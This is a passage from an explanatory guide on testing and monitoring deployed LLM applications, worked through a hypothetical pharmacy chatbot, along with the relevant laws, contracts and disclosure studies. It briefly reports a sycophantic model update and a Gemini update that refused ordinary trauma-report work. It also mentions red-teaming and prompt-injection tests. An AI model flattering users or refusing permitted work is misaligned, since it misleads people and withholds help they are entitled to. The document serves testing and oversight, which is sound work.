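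A small release exposes fewer people, but each Spanish dosing answer is as likely to be wrong as before. It is useful for finding unknown problems, but the chain already knows about this one. Human review takes a third of the staff time that transfers do, but about 20 wrong doses a year would still reach customers. A delay is the safest choice for Spanish speakers, though it also keeps the assistant from English speakers, even though it passed in English. The new test would need new questions because the developers have seen the old ones.

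The chain therefore narrows the product and releases it to a small group. This has a drawback that the first mark does not measure. Under the chain's own definition, every transfer is a false refusal, so fixing one missed mark would have made the chain miss another. Changing the definition is reasonable, since the customer does get an answer, but Spanish speakers will wait longer for it, so the arrangement should have an end date.

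The narrowed version also needs testing, because the transfer rule may miss dosing questions that never mention a dose, such as "Can I take another one?" If the rule misses 5% of the Spanish dosing questions, the assistant would still give a wrong dose about once a month in a full launch and about once every 22 months in a 5% release.

### Releasing in stages

Microsoft recommends phased delivery, in which a limited group uses the system and reports problems before the developer releases it more widely. For the pharmacy, the main advantage is that people can read nearly every important exchange. With a 5% release, the assistant gets about 85 English dosing questions a day, and a pharmacist can check all the answers in under three hours. With a full launch, the same check would take 57 hours a day.

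After about five weeks, the chain would have 3,000 graded answers. If none were wrong, that would be enough to conclude that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The chain should pick the visitors at random, because volunteers are likely to be more patient with software than other customers are.

OpenAI also ran a small trial, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, but none of these showed sycophancy in enough detail. Ratings can miss errors, because a customer may well give a thumbs-up to a clear, friendly reply that states the wrong dose.

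### Why approval expires

The chain has approved one version of the assistant but does not control every part of it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. GPT-5 and o3 shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.1 only three months, until 14 January 2027.

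When a base model is retired, the models fine-tuned from it are retired too. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, so a pharmacy with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have to start training any replacement with OpenAI before that date. OpenAI also set its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to Promptfoo, so developers should keep their own copies of test questions and past results.

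A provider can also change a model without warning. Ma, Yang and Kästner describe this as a problem for anyone who uses a model through an API in *(why) is my prompt getting worse?*. In a case study on detecting toxic text, they found that updates can worsen performance and affect which prompt a developer should use.

Developers reported a more serious case in May 2025. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they complained that requests for a Gemini preview model dated 25 March were silently going to a newer version dated 6 May. One posted the response data from such a request, which named the May version. Others replied that Google had never promised to keep preview models the same.

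*You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* describes how the May version affected an app that turned accounts from survivors of rape and other trauma into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. In the post, the app's developer says that after the update the model refused to engage or produced empty boilerplate, even with every filter off. The post gives no refusal rates from before or after the update, so it is unclear how often this happened. But a short nightly test would have caught a change that large, and an alert for any change in the model version listed in each response would have caught the switch itself.

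On phones, developers may be unable to choose the model version. Apple's on-device model comes with the operating system, so customers with different versions of iOS may be using different models. Apple tells developers to keep running their test sets to track regressions, whenever they change their prompts or Apple updates the model. This testing would catch failures like those in the health app, whose prompts all failed on a test version of iOS 27, before customers encountered them.

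### When the developer makes the change

An application can get worse while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Users said the agent felt less intelligent.
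- It tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.
- It added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. After weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a developer who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

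Any of these could happen to the pharmacy. An instruction to keep replies under 60 words might lead the assistant to omit the warning about blood thinners. A test of quick, single questions would miss a bug that appears only when a customer comes back after lunch.

### Which tests to repeat

Regression testing means rerunning tests after a change and comparing the results with the earlier ones. Ordinary software should usually give the same output for the same input, but a language model can word a good answer in many ways, so developers have to compare the grades given to its answers.

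Total scores can hide the effect of a change. In a run of 200 questions, a drop of three percentage points is six answers, which could easily be chance. Comparing the versions question by question helps. If 40 of 1,000 questions went from pass to fail and 10 went from fail to pass, the change probably did harm, but if the numbers are 12 and 10, it is hard to tell.

The pharmacy might use this schedule:

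| Change | What it could break | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| None that the chain knows of | Anything, if the provider changed something silently | Every night, 200 fixed questions graded by rules and a judge model |
| New opening hours or returns page | Answers from that page | Questions about the page, plus the nightly set |
| New or revised leaflet | Doses and interactions | All questions about that medicine in both languages, graded by pharmacists, and a check that retrieval no longer finds the old leaflet |
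| New line in the system prompt | Almost any behaviour | The whole fixed set, including harmless questions and long or interrupted conversations |
| New filter or threshold | Catches and false refusals | Harmful and harmless requests through the complete application, in each language |
| New tool or wider permission | Money, records and resistance to prompt injection | Direct tests of the tool, the Rule of Two, red-teaming, then the whole fixed set |
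| New language or group of users | Everything for those users | New questions from people who know the group, then all tests for that group |
| New fine-tuning or a different model | Everything, including refusals | A full repeat, with pharmacists, red-teaming and a new decision |

OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The pharmacy should also include its adversarial questions, because representative requests will contain few of them.

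Several small changes can be risky together. OpenAI's sycophantic update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The chain should test the combination that customers will get, even if each part has already passed its tests.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It is also adding a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the product less capable. A small company would not have the resources to do all of this for every edit, but it could avoid editing the prompt just before a weekend.

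### What only use can show

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before launch cannot replace monitoring afterwards, because controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes monitoring methods as "nascent" and treats even how often to monitor as an open question.

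Users can report problems. Microsoft suggests buttons for marking a reply as "inaccurate", "harmful" or "incomplete", and OpenAI says a person should monitor the reporting channel. Anthropic at first found complaints about Claude Code hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, but users helped it find the product's faults, partly by sending specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. The pharmacy has a bigger problem, because a customer who receives a wrong dose usually doesn't know it is wrong.

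Pharmacists therefore need to read a random sample of conversations as well. Reading 200 a day takes almost seven hours. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, the sample will contain a failure about every five days. Conversations that a filter or customer has flagged will contain more failures, but only the random sample gives an estimate of the overall rate.

Automatic alerts are faster for anything a program can count, such as refunds per hour, blocked messages or transfers to a pharmacist. The chain should count these separately for each language and version. Anthropic's three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline.

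### Tracing abuse to one user

A safety identifier is a code that the application sends with each request so that the provider can tell one user's requests from another's. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. It suggests hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that does not show the original. For visitors who have not signed in, the application can send a session number.

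For the developer, the main benefit of user identifiers is that one abuser is less likely to get the whole service cut off. According to OpenAI, an organisation whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. If the developer provides identifiers, OpenAI can delay one user's replies while it runs more checks, or block that user. OpenAI applies similar rules to suspicious cybersecurity requests, and an organisation that doesn't provide identifiers may temporarily lose access altogether.

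OpenAI says it may block identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it cannot currently unblock them. If a family shares a login at a pharmacy chain, one teenager's questions about poisons could cut off the whole family. The chain can have OpenAI's notices sent to its support staff, and it should give blocked customers another way to reach a pharmacist.

The chain needs its own controls for other abuse, since OpenAI will not notice repeated attempts to get a refund for the same parcel. Google suggests giving each user a unique ID and limiting how many requests they can make in a given period. Microsoft adds that developers should be able to block abusive users and, where appropriate, offer them a way to appeal.

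### Switching it off

Microsoft tells developers to plan how they will respond to an incident, estimate how long the response will take, and make sure they can quickly return to an earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, during which the pharmacy's assistant would have another 50,000 conversations.

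The chain may also be unable to return to an earlier model. For example, developers using OpenAI's standard API cannot go back to GPT-5 after 11 December 2026. The chain therefore needs a fallback that doesn't use a model, such as a page with the leaflets and a pharmacist's telephone number. Separate switches for refunds and dosing answers would let staff turn off the faulty part and leave the rest running. Someone on the night shift should have permission to use the switches, and the chain should time a practice run before launch.

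### New tests and private conversations

Developers should add failures found in real use to the fixed test set, as they do with the red team's findings. After its rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

To find such failures, staff have to read what people tell a pharmacy. A sample of 200 conversations a day is 73,000 a year, and some will be about pregnancy, HIV or suicide. Microsoft says developers should collect usage data only in line with privacy law and their own commitments. Apple says people should understand what data an app collects with their feedback and how the developer uses it. Customers who learn that staff may read their messages may stop asking the questions they most need to ask.

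Reading fewer conversations protects more people's privacy but makes failures slower to find. If they read 100 a day, the pharmacists would see a failure about every ten days. The chain can reduce the intrusion by letting only pharmacists read the sample, removing names and order numbers first, and deleting the conversations after a few weeks. Software will miss some identifying details, such as a daughter's school or an unusual illness. When a conversation becomes a test question, a pharmacist should rewrite it with an invented customer, keeping only the details that caused the mistake.

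## Laws, standards and contracts that require testing

So far, the pharmacy chain has tested its assistant because its model provider advises testing and because a wrong dose could put a customer in hospital. Laws, government standards and contracts also require some developers to test, or at least to show that their safeguards work. Few of these rules set a numerical threshold that an application must meet, and the main European testing duties have not started yet.

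| Demand | Force in December 2026 | Who it applies to | Minimum result | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but testing duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider | Thresholds the provider sets in advance | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, sexual images and child abuse material | Law since 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems that could foreseeably make them | Safeguards that reliably prevent it | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
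| California, companion chatbots | Law since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol on suicide, with no test score | Lawsuits by people harmed |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard that supports binding rules | Generative AI services for the public | 90% safe replies, plus limits on refusals | Possible trouble registering the service |
| England, product safety standards | Government guidance | Suppliers to schools and colleges | "Sufficient" testing | Schools may buy another product |
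| Model providers' terms | Contract | Customers and licensees | Usually none | Loss of access or of the licence |
| Singapore's Starter Kit and the NIST profile | Voluntary | Any developer | Each organisation sets its own | No direct penalty |

### When the EU's AI Act requires tests

The AI Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than the guides do. Anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is its provider, even if another company trained the model. If the pharmacy chain had shops in Ireland and Spain, it would be the provider of its assistant and also a "deployer", because it uses the assistant in its business.

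A company that buys a finished system also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if a company bought a general customer-service chatbot and used it to decide which callers need an ambulance, it would take over the provider's duties from the chatbot's maker.

The EU AI Act's general duty to test applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. For a pharmacy, the most relevant example is medical devices.

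An assistant that quotes leaflets probably isn't high-risk under either rule. If it calculated a dose from a child's weight, it might count as medical device software. If it told some customers to call an ambulance and others to wait, it might be doing emergency triage. A few lines in the system prompt could add either feature and bring a full set of legal duties, so the chain would need legal advice first. If the chain adds neither feature, the Act doesn't require it to check any doses, even though a wrong dose is the harm it fears most.

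The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page that reproduces the Act, gives the testing rule for high-risk systems. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose before putting it on the market or into service. The tests must also help the provider choose measures against the risks and ensure that the system performs consistently.

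High-risk systems will therefore need pass marks fixed in advance, which IMDA recommends and Meta's guides leave out, but the provider still chooses the pass mark. "No failures in 30 questions" and "no failures in 3,000" would both qualify, and a regulator would have to argue that the first was not appropriate for a medical product. The delayed technical standards should eventually make that easier to argue.

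### The current European timetable

The late standards are one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. National authorities were not ready either. The testing duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have started in August 2026. The amended dates are:

- **2 December 2026:** the ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect.
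- **2 December 2027:** testing and other duties start for high-risk systems on the Annex III list.
- **2 August 2028:** the same duties start for high-risk systems covered by product law, including medical devices.

Systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles, includes one exception: providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

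Companies benefit from this exemption if they launch early and then leave the design unchanged. A developer could put off a useful safety improvement to keep the exemption. The exemption was easier to apply to a machine than it will be to a chatbot whose developers edit its prompt every week. Replacing the base model might well be a significant change, while adding a page of opening hours presumably would not be.

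The new ban applies to far more applications than the high-risk rules do. It covers any system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also covers any system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The developer of a photo-editing app would struggle to demonstrate this without adversarial tests.

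Those tests create a legal problem because making child sexual abuse material is a crime. The explanatory text says the ban should not stop legitimate red-teaming, but makes this depend on defences in national law. A developer should therefore get legal advice before testing rather than rely on its good intentions. The pharmacy's assistant produces only text about medicines and orders, so the ban is unlikely to affect it.

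### What model providers must tell developers

The Act also entitles developers to some of the information they need. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies building on general-purpose models need to understand those models well, both to integrate them and to meet their own legal duties. Article 53 therefore requires model providers to supply documentation, and Annex XII sets its minimum contents.

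Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's guide, lists much of what the documentation must contain:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- how the model works with other software and hardware
- its architecture, number of parameters, and formats for inputs and outputs

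Most of this is about how a developer connects the model. The documentation must also give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII does not specifically require safety test results. The pharmacy could receive complete documentation and still not know whether anyone had tested the model's refusals in Spanish.

Model providers have had these duties since August 2025, though models already on the market at that point have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, commits signatories to keep the documentation up to date. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) describes an exception for free open-source models. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence might qualify it for that exception, and developers building on it would then depend on what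 Meta chooses to publish.

The open-source exception does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also carry out adversarial testing. If a pharmacy builds an application on such a model, the provider will have had to red-team the model, but there may be no requirement for anyone to test the application.

Developers of high-risk systems get more help. When a developer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its known limitations and failure modes, and give the developer technical access for testing where relevant. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many software companies will probably put that statement in their standard terms.

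Developers of high-risk systems must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of their models and tools. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company would probably struggle to sign such an agreement with everyone who downloads its model's weights.

### State laws in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the AI Act. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. States have passed narrower laws, several of them about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support.

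California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol that prevents their chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires reminders and a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts.

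Neither law sets a pass mark, so an operator could formally comply with a protocol that fails in long conversations, where models often do worst. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year on crisis referrals, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, so operators will need some way to detect such thoughts.

California's law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, and that exclusion should cover the pharmacy's assistant. It would be less certain to apply if the chain gave the assistant a name, let it remember past conversations, and had it ask lonely customers about their day.

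Laws on high-risk systems are less settled. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect, which changed the deadline for any developer that had planned its tests around the original text.

### China's numerical minimum

China has the clearest numerical requirements for testing. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public through an interface or an API, and mainly targets services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

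The "T" in its number marks the standard as recommended, but it has more force than that suggests because Chinese authorities use it when registering services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes the requirements as practical detail for the Interim Measures of 2023, the regulations that directly govern these services. A company that ignores the standard may therefore struggle to show that it meets the binding rules.

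The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including health and privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

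The standard's assessment method specifies the size of the test as well as the result:

- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports. It must update the bank at least monthly.
- People grade the replies to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software grades the replies to at least 1,000. At least 90% of replies must be free of the listed risks in both tests.
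- The company needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers use at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions the model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. However, the standard treats many answers on those subjects as violations.

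A service can pass despite serious failures. The standard requires only 20 questions on gross inaccuracy in the question bank, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might include about ten. A medical service could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. Services that give medical information must also have protections suited to the risk, but the standard gives no figure for them.

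The 90% mark, the best-known numerical minimum, also applies to the model's original output, before any filtering or other processing. It therefore measures model-level safety more than system-level safety. A weak model could fail even if an excellent filter would catch its unsafe output, and a sound model could pass despite being connected to a faulty refund tool.

Companies must assess safety again after important model updates. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group that published the English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

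### England's standards for schools

The British Department for Education published *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards, in January 2025 and updated it on 19 January 2026. The standards apply to England and mainly address companies that supply schools and colleges.

Suppliers should do "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test each new version or model before release. For products that children use, testing should include children. The department accepts that companies further up the supply chain, such as the one that trained the model, must meet some of the standards, but it makes the supplier dealing with the school responsible for checking that they do.

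The standards contain no pass marks, but many of the behaviours they describe are easy to turn into tests. Filters should work throughout a conversation, across languages, and on misspelled words. A tutoring product should offer hints before a full solution. It should detect signs of distress, including sudden increases in night-time use, and alert the school's safeguarding lead. It should also avoid phrases such as "I think", which might make a child treat it as a person.

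"Sufficient" is harder to test. The department is working with the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* project to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice. That should help suppliers, though they can't work out from an example of a good reply how many bad ones to accept.

The standards themselves carry no penalty. Schools can use them to choose products, so a supplier that ignores them may lose sales. It may also break one of the laws the standards refer to. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005, for example, require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The Online Safety Act requires risk assessments from services within its scope, including generative AI services that let users share content or that search live websites.

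### Extra duties in providers' contracts

A developer not covered by any of these rules is still bound by a contract with its model provider. The contract's main extra duties concern health, law, money and children, and they require a qualified person more often than a test.

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids unlicensed practice in medicine, law or finance. It also forbids processing people's health information without the rights and consents that the law requires, which would matter as soon as the pharmacy connected its order records to the model. The policy's ban on uses that risk death or bodily harm includes those related to "regulated/controlled substances". A pharmacy sells such substances legally, and Meta presumably did not mean to stop it from explaining a codeine leaflet, but a cautious chain would ask Meta whether this use is allowed.

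Developers also agree not to "allow others" to use the model in forbidden ways. A developer who leaves an application open to obvious misuse might therefore break the policy if customers misuse it. The policy does not specify how much testing would be enough to avoid a breach.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. In its separate safety guidance, OpenAI only recommends red-teaming and human review, though it calls review especially critical in high-stakes fields. On the same page, OpenAI tells developers whose applications serve minors to also follow its Under-18 guidance. That instruction is firmer than the surrounding recommendations, but it appears on a page of best practices, so it is unclear whether ignoring it would by itself breach a contract.

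Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets requirements for high-risk uses aimed at consumers, including healthcare, legal and financial guidance. A qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the customer, and the business must disclose its use of AI. Anthropic also requires organisations whose products minors use to have extra safeguards, such as age checks and content filters.

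This duty could change the pharmacy's plans more than any law. If dosing answers count as medical guidance, a pharmacist would have to approve all 2,000 of them each day. At one minute each, that would take about 33 hours a day, or just over four eight-hour shifts. Even perfect test results would not remove the duty, because it depends on what the assistant does and not on how often it makes mistakes. Showing the leaflet's dosage table instead might avoid the duty, but the chain should agree with the provider in writing on whether a table counts as guidance.

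A provider can cut off a customer much faster than a regulator can impose a fine, but the provider has to notice the breach first, and it rarely sees the finished application.

### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's Starter Kit is the most practical of the voluntary frameworks because it is about applications. IMDA developed it from tests by more than 30 companies and consulted over 60. It names five risks and the tests for each:

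| Risk | IMDA's tests | What the pharmacy could try |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions inside and outside the application's subject | A dose from a leaflet, then a question about tax |
| Bias in decisions | Compare results between groups, or change one personal detail | The same refund request under an English and a Spanish name |
| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how easily, and whether the application is too cautious | Requests for help with poisoning, mixed with safety questions from parents |
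| Data leakage | What kinds of data leak, how easily, and whether the application is too cautious | Attempts to read another customer's orders |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks and instructions hidden in documents | Commands typed in the chat or placed in a gift message |

Developers first test the whole application from the outside. If the results are poor, they test parts such as retrieval, filters and the system prompt to find the cause. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks, including AILuminate for harmful content in a Western context, but none for bias or data leakage. What counts as a fair decision or sensitive data differs too much between applications for one test to suit them all.

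The kit has no penalties, but IMDA calls it a first step towards codifying standards for AI testing, so its advice may later become a requirement.

IMDA aligned the kit with the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile covers 12 risks, including invented facts and assistance with biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions, such as red-teaming and tests in conditions similar to real use. A small pharmacy chain would need to trim most of the actions, and the profile sets no pass marks. It matters legally mainly because others choose to rely on it.

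### What ignoring a guide could mean in court

A customer harmed by a wrong dose might sue the chain for negligence, which in most common-law countries means arguing that the chain did not take reasonable care. A responsible use guide does not bind the court, but the customer's lawyer could use it as evidence that the danger was known, a precaution was available, and the chain had read about both.

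The chain could be held liable even if other pharmacies don't test either. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugboat owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

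The customer would still have to show that testing would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult for rare faults. If the assistant gives a particular wrong answer once in 10,000 dosing questions, a test of 3,000 questions has only about a 26% chance of finding it. The customer would have a much stronger case if the assistant got the same leaflet wrong every time, because an hour of testing would have caught the error.

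Test records can help either side in a lawsuit. The chain's record is good evidence of care because it shows that the chain found three wrong doses in Spanish among 1,500 answers and sent those questions to a pharmacist. If the chain had launched the assistant unchanged, the same record would prove that it knew about the errors. Ignorance is a weak defence when the model card included an instruction to test, though the risk of creating such evidence might tempt a company to test less.

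A guide may also protect the company that wrote it. Meta could argue that it warned developers to test each application and that the pharmacy chain ignored the warning. The strength of that argument would depend on the fault, because a pharmacy can check its own leaflets but cannot repair a defect in the model's training.

Texas has written voluntary frameworks into law. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company accused under the act has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, or if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's profile or another recognised risk framework. A single model provider's guide might not count as a recognised framework. The defence covers only claims under that act,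 so it would not help against a negligence claim over a dose.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm. Skipping the tests for a high-risk system might trigger that presumption once the AI Act's duties apply, but ignoring Meta's guide would not, because the guide is not mandatory.

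Courts have only begun to hear claims about particular chatbots, so it is largely unclear how much weight a judge would give a responsible use guide. Lawyers on both sides have to argue from older cases about other products. If a guide has no pass marks, a judge also has little to measure developers against.

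## Whether developers do the testing, and who should

Few laws or contracts require application developers to run safety tests, so in most cases the developer decides whether to follow the guides. There is no good public count of how many follow them. The available evidence comes from studies of what companies publish, interviews with engineers, and a programme in Singapore in which outside firms tested companies' applications.

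### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. All could carry out general tasks with limited supervision, and each either attracted wide public interest or came from a prominent or highly valued developer. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information for each agent from documentation, websites and papers, without testing the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries.

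Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, which made 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the underlying model, though a case study in the same paper gives the number as two. Nine agents had published scores for task performance.

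A company with a blank entry may still have run the tests. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. A company may keep its results private because they would help attackers, competitors or customers who sue it. The researchers may also have missed some documents, since only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Either way, a buyer usually can't check whether the tests were done. For example, HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents from templates, said that an outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

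The sample also leaves out most of the developers the guides address. It excludes agents built for a single field, such as a pharmacy chain's assistant, and small companies have even less reason to publish test results. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found limited safety information a year earlier, but it used different criteria to choose agents, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

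### What model providers disclose

Application developers are meant to start from the provider's own results, and those are often missing as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model providers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Ten more companies, including Microsoft and Apple, did not take part, and one of the ten said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

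Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of their models' capabilities. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and three reported how well their protections worked. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

The same companies averaged 75% on a group of questions that includes whether they recommend protections to developers and supply documentation for responsible use, but only 32% on risks. For Llama 4, Meta scored 80% on the first group, 20% on risks and zero on the protections in the model itself. It told developers much more about how to make their products safe than about how safe the model was. Meta's 2026 reports on Muse contain far more test results, so these scores are out of date for its newer models.

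The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made several others stricter. The score measures openness, not safety. IBM scored 95, which means that a developer can find out a lot about IBM's models, including their faults.

### What interviews and outside tests show

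*Building Your Own Product Copilot* (Parnin, Soares and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products. The engineers had trouble at every stage. Testing was hard because the same input could produce a different answer each time, and some engineers ran each test ten times. They tested mostly to find out whether the product worked. They also worked at companies that were early to build such products, so they are not a representative sample of developers.

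Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot looked at applications more directly, matching 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms in early 2025. Sixteen of the applications were already live, though seven of those had only limited or trial users. Five served the public.

AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with Singapore's technology regulator, reports that most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Testers prioritized inaccurate or incomplete answers for 15 of the 17 applications, and security for only three. For 13 applications, they had difficulty finding or making suitable test data. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content.

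The pilot can't show how often the applications failed, because the organisers deliberately did not ask to see the results. The participants were also volunteers who cared enough about testing to let an outside firm test their applications. If even these organisations struggled to find test data, others probably find it at least as hard.

An outside tester can help find where an application goes wrong. In one project, the testing firm Softserve tested a Changi General Hospital application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answer, then added two checks on the steps in between. It checked whether the model had taken the right facts from the report, and it used ordinary code to work out what the medical guidelines recommended for those facts. Softserve could then trace a wrong recommendation to bad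 reading or bad reasoning. The pharmacy chain could split its dosing tests in the same way, checking first whether the assistant retrieved the right leaflet and then whether it copied the right dose.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how much work testing takes. It covers a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport. The testing firm PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts on six subjects, including illegal activities and hate. A judge model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and scores of 3 or more counted as failures. The airport's staff and the testers each spent about 50 hours, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform halfway through, so some test scripts stopped working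 and the team had to adjust them.

No accepted threshold defined good enough results for a public chatbot, so the airport judged the results against its own expectations. The account does not include failure rates.

### Three failures and the tests that might have caught them

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discounted bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after a trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the discount and was refused.

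He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the conversation took place before most companies had generative AI, so the chatbot may well have been an older, scripted kind.

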